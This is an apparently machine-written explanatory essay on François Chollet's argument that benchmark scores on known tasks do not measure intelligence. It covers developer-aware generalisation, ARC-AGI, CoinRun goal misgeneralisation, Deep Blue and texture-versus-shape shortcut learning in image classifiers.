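# Chollet's critique of AI benchmarks and the case for testing generalisation to unknown unknowns

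## What benchmarks measure and what Chollet objected to

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, criticised the field's reliance on benchmark scores in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers who know a task in advance can raise a system's score by building their own knowledge of the task into it or by adding training examples, without widening the range of new situations the system can handle. He concluded that tests of intelligence should use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have prepared for.

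Chollet's own attempt at such a test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It is now called ARC-AGI, after artificial general intelligence, the field's term for a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability. The first two versions consist of puzzles on coloured grids, and the third consists of games without instructions. A non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation, now runs the test. It grew out of a prize competition that Chollet launched in 2024 with Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, and both sit on its board. By November 2026 leading models had nearly saturated all three versions. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5%, 95.8% and 100%, though *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last figure drops to 70.3% under the standard set-up that the foundation uses to compare companies' models.

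### Training data, test sets and scores

Developers of a machine-learning system give a learning algorithm a collection of examples, the training data, instead of writing out the system's behaviour rule by rule. The algorithm adjusts the system (the "model") until its outputs fit those examples. A good fit proves little by itself, because a model that stored the examples would fit them perfectly. Researchers therefore hold back a second collection of examples, the test set, and score the model on that.

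*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark of this kind: a learning problem, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models. MNIST is an old and simple example. The problem is to identify the handwritten digit, from 0 to 9, in a small greyscale image, and the metric is accuracy, the share of images the model labels correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

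A figure like that is an estimate of something else. Write f for the model, xᵢ for the i-th test image, yᵢ for its correct label, and ℓ for a penalty, which is here 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Over n test images the model's measured error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

which is simply the share of test images that it gets wrong. What researchers want to know is the expected error,

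R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the average penalty over all the images that the same source could ever supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify treating the first quantity as an estimate of the second. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them. The test items must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. And there must be enough of them for the average to lie close to its long-run value. Researchers can relax these conditions somewhat. If the model has come to depend on the test data, for instance, the estimate may still hold, but it may take a much larger test set to make it reliable.

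This argument applies only to the distribution that supplied the test items. A model that scores 99.87% on MNIST should do about as well on more digits from the same source, but the score doesn't justify expecting similar accuracy on house numbers in street photographs, let alone on letters. People still draw wider conclusions. Computer-vision researchers, for example, took rising scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as a sign of progress in image classification generally. Freiesleben and Zezulka think that such conclusions can be sound, but that each needs further assumptions, supported by their own evidence. They compare this with intelligence testing, where a psychologist has to justify inferring a person's general cognitive ability from their answers to a set of puzzles.

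### Why benchmarks drove progress

Testing on shared, held-back data became the norm after AI research repeatedly fell short of its promises. In 1966 the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research was supported by the US defence agency DARPA, asked a group of students to construct "a significant portion of a visual system" over one summer. Researchers kept failing to deliver on promises of that scale, the government cut their funding, and DARPA's staff had no good way to tell whether a project was making progress. In the late 1980s the agency adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Every team worked on the same concrete problem with the same public data, and evaluators scored the results on data the teams had not seen. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA with much of this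 change, which began in speech recognition and machine translation.

The framework changed researchers' daily work as well as how agencies decided what to fund. When evaluations were infrequent, a team might wait a long time to learn whether an idea had helped. With an automatic test, it could change one thing, rerun the test and keep the change if the score rose. *More than Marketing?* (2024), following the linguist Kenneth Church, describes this "hill climbing" as a key benefit of the DARPA evaluations.

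Chollet accepts that benchmarks have advantages and calls them a major driver of progress in AI. The test set is fixed, so other groups can reproduce a result. It is also the same for everyone and inexpensive to run many times. Human judges are worse in all these respects. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, relies on them, but Chollet notes that researchers seldom use human judges because they are expensive, subjective and impossible to automate.

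The annual ImageNet competition illustrates how quickly results on a shared test can improve. According to AI Impacts (2020), every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images in both 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%, while every other entrant still mislabelled at least 25%. ImageNet then remained central to image-classification research for most of a decade.

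Benchmarking has lasted longer than statistical theory would suggest. The theory calls for locking the test set away, because competitors who repeatedly tune their models against the same items may end up fitting the quirks of those items. Machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets online for anyone to download. In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and partly explains why they worked anyway. Models mostly keep their ranking from one dataset to another, although their accuracy figures change even between similar datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked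 in the same order as on ImageNet.

This is good evidence that a benchmark can pick out the better of two methods. It is weaker evidence about any particular trained system, because the researchers retrained every model on the new data before ranking it. The choice of design carried over, but the classifier that could tell a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer did not itself learn to do anything else. Hardt adds that even the rankings have become harder to trust now that language models are trained on huge, barely curated portions of the web, because evaluators no longer know which models were trained on material resembling the test.

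### Two views of intelligence

Whether a benchmark score measures intelligence depends on what intelligence is, and researchers have never agreed on that. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Chollet sees two ideas in that sentence. Achieving goals requires skill at particular tasks. Doing so in a wide range of environments requires generality and adaptation, and therefore learning if nobody has listed the environments beforehand. He found at least one of these ideas in nearly every definition of intelligence, though often not both, and traced each through the history of AI.

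Minsky held the first view. In 1968 he defined AI as the science of getting machines to do things that "would require intelligence if done by humans", and in *The Society of Mind* (1986) he described the mind as a large collection of fairly fixed, special-purpose programs. On this view, researchers would build an intelligent machine by encoding human skills as formal rules and human knowledge as databases, and test it by seeing which tasks it could do. Learning played so small a role that AI textbooks often left it out until the mid-1980s.

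The other idea is as old as the field. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine might acquire skills much as a child does, and compared the child's brain to a new notebook with "lots of blank sheets". In 1958 the computer scientist Richard Friedberg wrote that for any activity we want a machine to take over, we must either understand it exactly enough to spell out every step or build a machine that can manage without being told. John McCarthy, another of AI's founders, wanted machines that could do what the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo later paraphrased as "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". McCarthy only partly belongs in the learning camp, because he expected generality to come from better knowledge bases.

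The two definitions call for different tests. A program that beats strong players at chess satisfies Minsky's definition, however it was prepared. Applying McCarthy's requires knowing whether its developers prepared it for chess, because if they did, the victory does not count.

The psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a similar distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence, in a theory that Chollet cites in its 1971 form. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on Chollet's test, defines crystallised intelligence as the ability to apply memorised skills to familiar problems, and fluid intelligence as the ability to solve novel problems from little prior knowledge and few examples. Someone who does long division by the method taught at school is using crystallised intelligence, but would need fluid intelligence to work out the rule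 behind an unfamiliar sequence of shapes. Chollet maps task skill onto crystallised intelligence and the ability to acquire skills onto fluid intelligence, and he wants AI researchers to measure the latter.

Chollet thinks the two older views of the human mind, as a collection of fixed programs and as a blank slate, are both probably wrong. He thinks people and animals combine a good deal of built-in knowledge with a good deal of experience. A test that compares two learners fairly therefore has to account for what each started with.

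### The game victories of the 2010s

By 2019 deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, dominated the field. Its methods belonged to the learning tradition, because a network starts with random settings and gets its skills from examples. Chollet complained that researchers still tested it in Minsky's way, by its skill at chosen tasks.

The most prominent of those tasks were games. DeepMind built AlphaGo to play Go, its successor AlphaZero to play Go, chess and the Japanese board game shogi, and another system to play the video game StarCraft. OpenAI built Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight for control of a map. The companies staged widely publicised matches against top human players and presented the projects as steps towards general intelligence. OpenAI, for example, described Five as a step towards systems that could handle "the complexity and uncertainty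 of the real world".

Chollet noted that OpenAI had trained Five on 45,000 years' worth of play. The system beat top players at a restricted version of Dota 2, with 16 characters instead of the more than 100 in the full game. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions within days found strategies that reliably beat it.

The public's wins are direct evidence that Five's skill had gaps, even in the game it had trained for. The short list of characters shows only where OpenAI stopped training, not how quickly Five would have learnt to play the others. To judge Five as a learner, we would need to know that speed, and a match against champions does not measure it, whatever the result.

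Some researchers had already built benchmarks with more than one task. GLUE and SuperGLUE combine several language tasks, and the Arcade Learning Environment combines Atari video games. Chollet thought these suites were useful, but held that they still tested skill, just at more tasks. Developers know every task beforehand and are expected to practise on them. Designers of human intelligence tests, by contrast, assume that the person taking the test has not rehearsed the questions.

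Chollet says plainly that task scores are the right measure when the task itself is the goal. In protein-structure prediction, for example, biologists wanted the structures, and it made no difference to them whether the model could do anything else. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind shared in a 2024 Nobel Prize for models that, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, far outperformed all earlier methods on CASP, a benchmark contest that has run since 1994. Chollet's objection applies when people take a score as a sign of progress towards general AI, or when a system has to cope with events its designers did not plan for, as a household robot or a fully self-driving car must. He suspected that researchers who wanted such systems kept testing for narrow skill because the field lacked clear concepts of intelligence, skill and generalisation, and had no good measures of the broader abilities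 they wanted.

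## Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and degrees of generalisation

Testing on tasks that nobody has prepared for requires some account of what makes a task new. Chollet loosely defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those "previously encountered". He then points out that this phrase is ambiguous, because it could mean encountered by the system alone or by the system and the people who built it.

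System-centric generalisation is a system's ability to handle situations that the system itself has not met. If an engineer trains an image classifier on labelled photographs, its error on other photographs measures this ability. The expected error R(f) also measures it. These measures do not account for any knowledge the engineer put into the system before training.

Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. Chollet illustrates it with a classifier that learns nothing. An engineer studies N photographs, writes fixed classification rules, and runs them on other photographs. The program has no training data, so every photograph is new to it in a purely system-centric sense, even the N from which the engineer derived the rules. Those N are not new in the developer-aware sense, because the engineer has seen them. Chollet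 notes that the two notions coincide if we treat the developer as part of the system.

He applies both to people, treating evolution as the developer. Individuals adapt quickly to situations that are new to them, and people today also cope with situations that no human faced while the species was evolving.

### Four degrees of generalisation

Chollet also grades generalisation by how far the new cases depart from the old ones. He puts systems that do not generalise at all at the bottom, because nothing about their task is uncertain. His example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe by exhaustive search. The board has nine squares, each empty or marked X or O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and the program can check them all.

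A sorting algorithm that has been proven correct will sort many lists that nobody has ever written down. Read literally, the definition of developer-aware generalisation seems to cover those lists. Chollet excludes them because the proof already shows that the algorithm will sort every list correctly. Generalisation therefore requires both an unfamiliar input and prior doubt about whether the system could handle it.

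Local generalisation, or robustness, is the ability to handle new points from a known distribution, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after training on a dense enough sample of examples. Chollet calls this adapting to "known unknowns". For example, a classifier generalises locally if it trains on many labelled pictures of cats and dogs and can then sort new pictures of the same size and kind. Its developers know what sort of pictures to expect, but not which ones. Chollet thinks machine learning has been concerned with this degree of generalisation since the 1950s.

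Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is "adaptation to unknown unknowns across a broad category of related tasks". A flexible system copes without further human intervention, including in situations its creators could not have foreseen. Chollet equates this with human-level ability in a single domain, such as driving or housework, and in 2019 he said that arguably no AI system had it.

Extreme generalisation is "adaptation to unknown unknowns across an unknown range of tasks and domains". These tasks share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species. He calls this ability "generality" when it covers the tasks and domains of human experience.

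### New levels of a known game

A test can consist entirely of unseen cases and still measure only local generalisation. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game for studying agents that learn from rewards. Researchers commonly tested such agents on the same levels used for training. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program builds each level from a number, the seed, so researchers can make as many levels as they like and keep some for testing. The team trained agents on different numbers of levels. The average results for the better of two network designs were as follows.

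| Levels available for training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent with only 100 levels to practise on did much worse on new levels than on those it had practised. The gap disappeared when the supply was unlimited and the agent trained on about two million levels. Chollet still calls this local generalisation, because the test levels are new samples from a known distribution. The developers also have the program that generates the levels, so they can prepare for every level without foreseeing any particular one.

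Such agents failed after a small change to the game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, hardly better than the 55.50% of a baseline agent. An agent can score that well without looking for the coin, because it will often run into the coin by accident.

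The problem was easy to fix once the developers knew about it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere. Training on a few altered levels had made the moved coin a known unknown. Even the original experiment did not test developer-aware generalisation, because the researchers who trained the agents also chose the change.

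For a proper test of broad generalisation, Chollet suggests that an independent arbiter write variants of a game with new rules and hide them from the developers. The score would depend on how much experience the system needed to master each variant. A system trained on Dota 2, for example, might have to learn League of Legends, a different game of the same genre.

### Unforeseen roads and strange kitchens

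Chollet's examples of broad generalisation are a fully self-driving car and a robot that passes the coffee test. Self-driving cars have since provided a real case. On 20 December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though a car would occasionally ask for confirmation before going on. The company said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But some cars froze and blocked traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) commented that broken traffic lights should be routine for a self-driving car, and that the danger was cars losing contact with the humans who assist them remotely.

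A dark signal was a known unknown, and the 7,000 successful crossings suggest that Waymo's plan for it mostly worked. Whether the wider blackout was an unknown unknown depends on what the engineers had considered beforehand, which we can't infer from the number of crossings. Either way, Chollet's broad generalisation rules out further human intervention, so a car that needs a person's confirmation falls short of it. Waymo has since promised to improve its software for power failures, so its developers will have planned for the next blackout.

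The coffee test, which Chollet credits to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A robot arm from the University of Edinburgh can do part of this. According to The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges*, the arm takes a verbal instruction, looks for a mug, works out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms, and mixes the drink.

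By Chollet's own standard, however, the test has a weakness, because developers know the task in advance. A company could train a robot in so many kitchens that a new one would be just another sample from a familiar distribution, and passing would require only local generalisation. We could interpret a pass only if we knew how the developers had prepared the robot.

### How this differs from distribution shift

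Machine-learning researchers usually discuss novelty in terms of probability distributions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as a difference between the training and test distributions (p_train ≠ p_test). Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well despite such a shift.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs x, p(x), changes while the relation between inputs and their labels y, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. In a label shift, the frequencies of the labels, p(y), change, but the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. In a concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes, so the same input may need a different label. *Handling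 Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) instead uses "concept shift" for classes that first appear at test time.

All of these notions are system-centric, because they compare the test data with the training data regardless of what the developers knew. An engineer who trains a model on daytime images may know that people also drive at night. The moved coin was also a distribution shift, even though the researchers had planned it.

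The definitions also work best when training and test inputs overlap. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the existing definition of concept shift fails without this overlap, and they propose a more general measure. If an input never occurs in training, the training distribution does not determine p(y|x) for it, so there is nothing to compare the test labels with. This often happens at Chollet's higher degrees of generalisation, since an unforeseen task may have its own kind of input and its own standard for a correct answer.

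### What is new to a model trained on the web?

It is hard to find anything that clearly lies outside the training distribution of a language model trained on much of the web. *Contextures* (2025) argues that for foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data), it is enough to study shifts in which the test inputs stay within the range of the training inputs. That may be reasonable for inputs, but a task can be new even when its inputs are familiar. For example, a puzzle written in ordinary English sentences can ask for something that nobody has written about.

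Researchers can be sure that test material is new to a model if they control all its training data, but nobody has that assurance about a commercial model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories that should contain no typos. Adding typos to the test stories therefore made them new to the model.

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) want evaluators to test "novelty-based generalization". They define this, much as Chollet would, as success on problems that did not appear in the system's training or development. They picture a ring around each training example and accept only test items that fall outside every ring, but they don't specify how to measure similarity or how wide the rings should be. They also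 report that every major language model they had tested showed detailed knowledge of the contents of standard test sets from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions.

Chollet's definition requires a task to be new to both the system and its developers, and web training changes which of these requirements is harder to meet. The developer of a hand-written program knows far more about the task than the program has received as data, whereas a web-trained model has processed far more text than its developers could read. A puzzle may therefore be new to everyone at the company but familiar to the model. The definition still applies, but developers can't tell from their own memories whether a task is new to the model.

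An exact copy of a test item in the training data surely counts as a previous encounter. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, propose a wider, functional criterion, under which a training item duplicates a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. One of their pairs is two programs that flatten a list containing other lists. The programs share little wording and work differently, but they do the same job. Similarity of topic alone doesn't meet the criterion, and in their experiments it didn't produce the gains that duplicates did.

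This criterion usefully connects "encountered" with what the model could have learnt. But it also counts a task as encountered if the training data included a more general problem with the same solution. Without a limit on how general that problem can be, every long division exercise would be a repeat for anyone who had learnt the method. People normally count applying a general method to a new case as a modest kind of generalisation, so the criterion needs such a limit.

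It seems better to treat novelty as a matter of degree, and several groups already do:

- *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) includes "Atypicality" among the scales on which it rates test questions from 0 to 5 or more, to allow for similar material in the training data.
- Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, search the training data for passages close in meaning to a model's output, and calibrate the result against a human reference.
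- The ARC Prize Foundation compares programs. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), two games are probably too alike if one program can solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put end to end.

Chollet's formal measure of generalisation difficulty is also graded, from 0 to 1.

These measures can give different results. A CoinRun level with the coin moved looks almost the same as a training level, yet the agent that succeeded on the training levels failed when the coin was moved. Under all of these measures, novelty depends on the system as well as the test. Chollet's local generalisation assumes that a system has seen a dense sample of examples, so a task may require broad generalisation from one system but only local generalisation from another whose developers trained it on thousands of similar tasks.

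### The No Free Lunch objection

The No Free Lunch theorems of the 1990s appear to show that no learner can be good at unforeseen tasks in general. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) summarise the version for problems with two possible labels, in which every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right on average across all such problems.

Suppose a learner has seen the labels of some inputs and must label a new one 0 or 1. For every possible labelling rule that fits what it has seen and gives the new input a 1, there is another that gives it a 0 and is otherwise identical. Whatever the learner answers, it is right under exactly half of the rules that fit, and the same holds for every further input. This argument gives all the rules equal weight, and *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under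 that assumption the training data provide no evidence about the test labels.

Chollet accepts the theorem but argues that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible problems, and he restricts his claim to those within human experience. He thinks human intelligence is specialised in the same way as the human body. Our bodies can climb Everest and play basketball, which evolution did not prepare them for, but they would fail in most of the universe. Similarly, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point. They handle shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

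Goldblum and colleagues base their answer on the complexity of data rather than on people. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Almost all possible data are incompressible. At most about one binary string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, but real data sets compress well. The team also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images. Networks designed for photographs learnt to predict the labels from these images better than chance. A learner that prefers simple rules can therefore do well on many unrelated real problems.

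This answer to the theorem assumes only that the world has structure, so Chollet could give it without restricting himself to human tasks. His separate reason for the restriction is that human-relevant tasks are the only ones researchers can meaningfully assess at present. The drawback is that a machine could be excellent at learning things no human can learn and get no credit for it.

The same disagreement came up in public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, then about to leave Meta, dismissed the concept of general intelligence, arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, though he granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is specialised,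 but like Hassabis he calls an ability "general" even if it is not universal.

### Can anyone write a test of unknown unknowns?

Chollet defines an unknown unknown as something that neither a system nor its developers anticipated. Other people may have anticipated it, so a test can contain unknown unknowns even though someone had to think of the tasks. The tasks only have to be kept secret from the system and its developers, which is why ARC has a private set.

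Keeping the tasks secret may not be enough if developers can work out how they were produced. Chollet saw this risk in tests whose tasks all come from one fixed program. The program is presumably simple, since the test's author had to write it, and a developer who reconstructed it could solve every task. He therefore made most ARC tasks without a generating program. This makes his method harder to reconstruct, but developers may still be able to exploit a human author's habits and the test's public format.

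*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways of preparing too closely for a test. In task-specific overfitting, developers use their knowledge of the published games and then report scores on those same games. In domain-specific overfitting, they build a system to play games of this type, for instance by training it on many artificial lookalikes. The games then become known unknowns in Chollet's terms, because the developers already know the type of game even though each hidden game may be new to them. The foundation tries to prevent this by deliberately making its hidden games different from the published ones, and by focusing its official ranking on systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test.

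Tasks also lose their novelty through use. Sculley and colleagues recommend treating an evaluation as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. Chollet had already written in 2019 that measuring developer-aware generalisation would take a constant supply of substantially new tasks.

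## Why a high score on a known task does not show intelligence

Writing new tasks all the time is expensive, and researchers would not need to do it if a high enough score on a familiar task proved that a system was intelligent. Chollet argues that no such score can prove this. We can set out his argument in five steps:

1. People and algorithms that optimise for a single measure will take any shortcut that raises it, often at the expense of whatever the measure leaves out.
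2. Developers who know a task in advance can solve it themselves and write their solution into a program.
3. Intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills, and having a particular skill is a different thing.
4. The intelligence behind such a program therefore lies in the process that produced it, which was the developers' thinking, and not in the program.
5. So skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks.

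Chollet supports the first step with the example of Kaggle competitions, where the winning models are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest. He thinks human researchers are as prone to this overspecialisation as gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors.

Intelligence tests illustrate the second step. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies like those in tests for people. Anyone who can see the questions in such a test can work out a general method for answering them and write it as code. Chollet comments that the developers are then the ones solving the test. (They can also buy skill with training data, without solving the task themselves.)

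To distinguish the process of intelligence from its product, Chollet imagines an engineer who works out how to solve one type of IQ question and writes the solution as a program. He considers the program no more intelligent than the "ink and paper" that record the proof of a theorem. The engineer is intelligent because they could have solved a vast range of other problems.

The third step is a definition. Someone who agrees with Minsky that intelligence is a matter of performing tasks can reject it, and the conclusion then no longer follows. Chollet concludes only that a high score does not show whether a system is intelligent. He does not infer that the system lacks intelligence, and he says that a machine trained from data may well have some.

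### What Newell wanted from chess

Chollet's main example is chess. He writes that in the 1970s many people thought chess required the full range of rational human thought. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, researchers found that they had learnt how to build a chess machine but had learnt little, if anything, about human cognition.

Chollet traces the earlier hope to *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, by the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell (1972), but Newell was proposing something different. He was addressing experimental psychologists, and worried that their many small, clever experiments would never add up to a theory of the mind. One of his remedies was to study a single complex task completely, and he suggested chess as a possible "target super-task". He noted that chess involves search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning.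 He wanted psychologists to explain how people learn and play the game, and how their general abilities contribute.

Deep Blue's victory doesn't refute Newell's proposal, because he did not predict that a machine would need all those abilities to win, and nobody built Deep Blue to explain human play. He also admitted that "no task is universal". One of his rules supports Chollet. He told experimenters to find out what method a subject is using, because the same person can do the same task in radically different ways.

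### How Deep Blue won

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2001) describes the machine they built to play Garry Kasparov. The first version lost to him 4–2 in 1996, and the second won 3.5–2.5 in 1997.

Deep Blue chose a move by looking ahead through possible moves and replies. Its 480 special-purpose chips together examined an average of 126 million positions per second in the longer searches of the 1997 match. In three minutes it could typically check every line of play to a depth of about 12 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and it followed some lines much further.

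To judge the positions it reached, the machine used chips that recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board. A position's score was essentially the sum of the values attached to its patterns. The team created or tuned the large majority of these by hand. After the 1996 defeat, it added patterns to correct particular weaknesses it had seen in the games against Kasparov and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

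One rule concerned rooks, which are more powerful on a column without pawns in the way. The team gave a rook about half the usual bonus if the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn, since a pawn moves to another column when it captures. Campbell and colleagues say this rule was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

Benjamin and three other grandmasters also helped to write an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand. Outside the book, Deep Blue gave a bonus to moves that had done well in a database of 700,000 games. It also had tables giving the result of any position with five or fewer pieces, but these played no critical part against Kasparov.

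Deep Blue is thus a good example of developers writing knowledge of a task into a program. The comparison with ink and paper fits it less well, because Deep Blue calculated moves in positions that nobody had analysed and beat a player whom its builders could not have beaten themselves. But it could not work out how to play a different game. People had worked out how to play chess for it, and had built much of the result into the hardware. Once the team had the chips, it could not even add a new chess pattern to them, and had to rely on awkward software patches or make do with the patterns it had.

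### Why we judge people differently

Chollet thinks we can safely infer that a human who plays chess well is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the person must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things.

In *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (2016), Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. The correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning was 0.24, so differences in one account for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.32 in young people, 0.11 in adults and 0.14 among ranked players. Some of the studies covered a narrow range of players, which tends to lower a correlation.

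Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on tests of cognitive ability. They found no reliable evidence that chess training improves other skills, and think the gap is more likely to exist because able people take up chess and do well at it. Expert players also rely heavily on knowledge that is useless outside chess, including tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces.

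A strong adult player's rating is therefore a poor guide to how that person's general ability compares with other people's. But Chollet's inference doesn't depend on such comparisons, because the correlations describe differences between people, while he relies on an ability that nearly everyone has. Someone who has learnt chess can usually also learn to cook, drive a car and find their way around a new city. We know this from long experience of people, and we have no such experience of a new machine that plays chess.

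### Texture instead of shape

Deep Blue's builders knew what they were putting into it, but a learning algorithm can find a shortcut that its developers neither intended nor noticed. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the positions. It had learnt to classify the objects by position instead of shape. Both rules give the same answers on the first set of test images, so no score on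 that set could have shown which one the network had learnt.

One system detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learnt to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and could make a reasonable guess about whether the patient had pneumonia from how common it was there.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) looked for a shortcut in networks trained on ImageNet. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and showed them to people and to ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

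A network can classify many ImageNet images without recognising the overall shape of objects. The same paper describes a network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show how the parts of an animal fit together. The correct label was still among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with the textures of random paintings, it classified by shape in 81% of cases. So the network was able to use shape, but the original task did little to require it.

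Later work has cast doubt on whether texture was the shortcut. The mixed images had the misleading texture in the background as well as on the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as the special training had. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that some of the textures contained recognisable outlines of objects.

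Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore removed one kind of information at a time. They smoothed away texture, or cut each image into square tiles and shuffled them. Large tiles leave an object's parts intact, while small ones break up the parts too. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each model kept. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text.

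| | Texture smoothed | 9 large tiles shuffled | 36 small tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depended mainly on local shape (the outlines of small parts) and that better training can largely correct this. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard networks favour texture when an image's shape and texture conflict, but its results support the view that training with language moves them towards shape.

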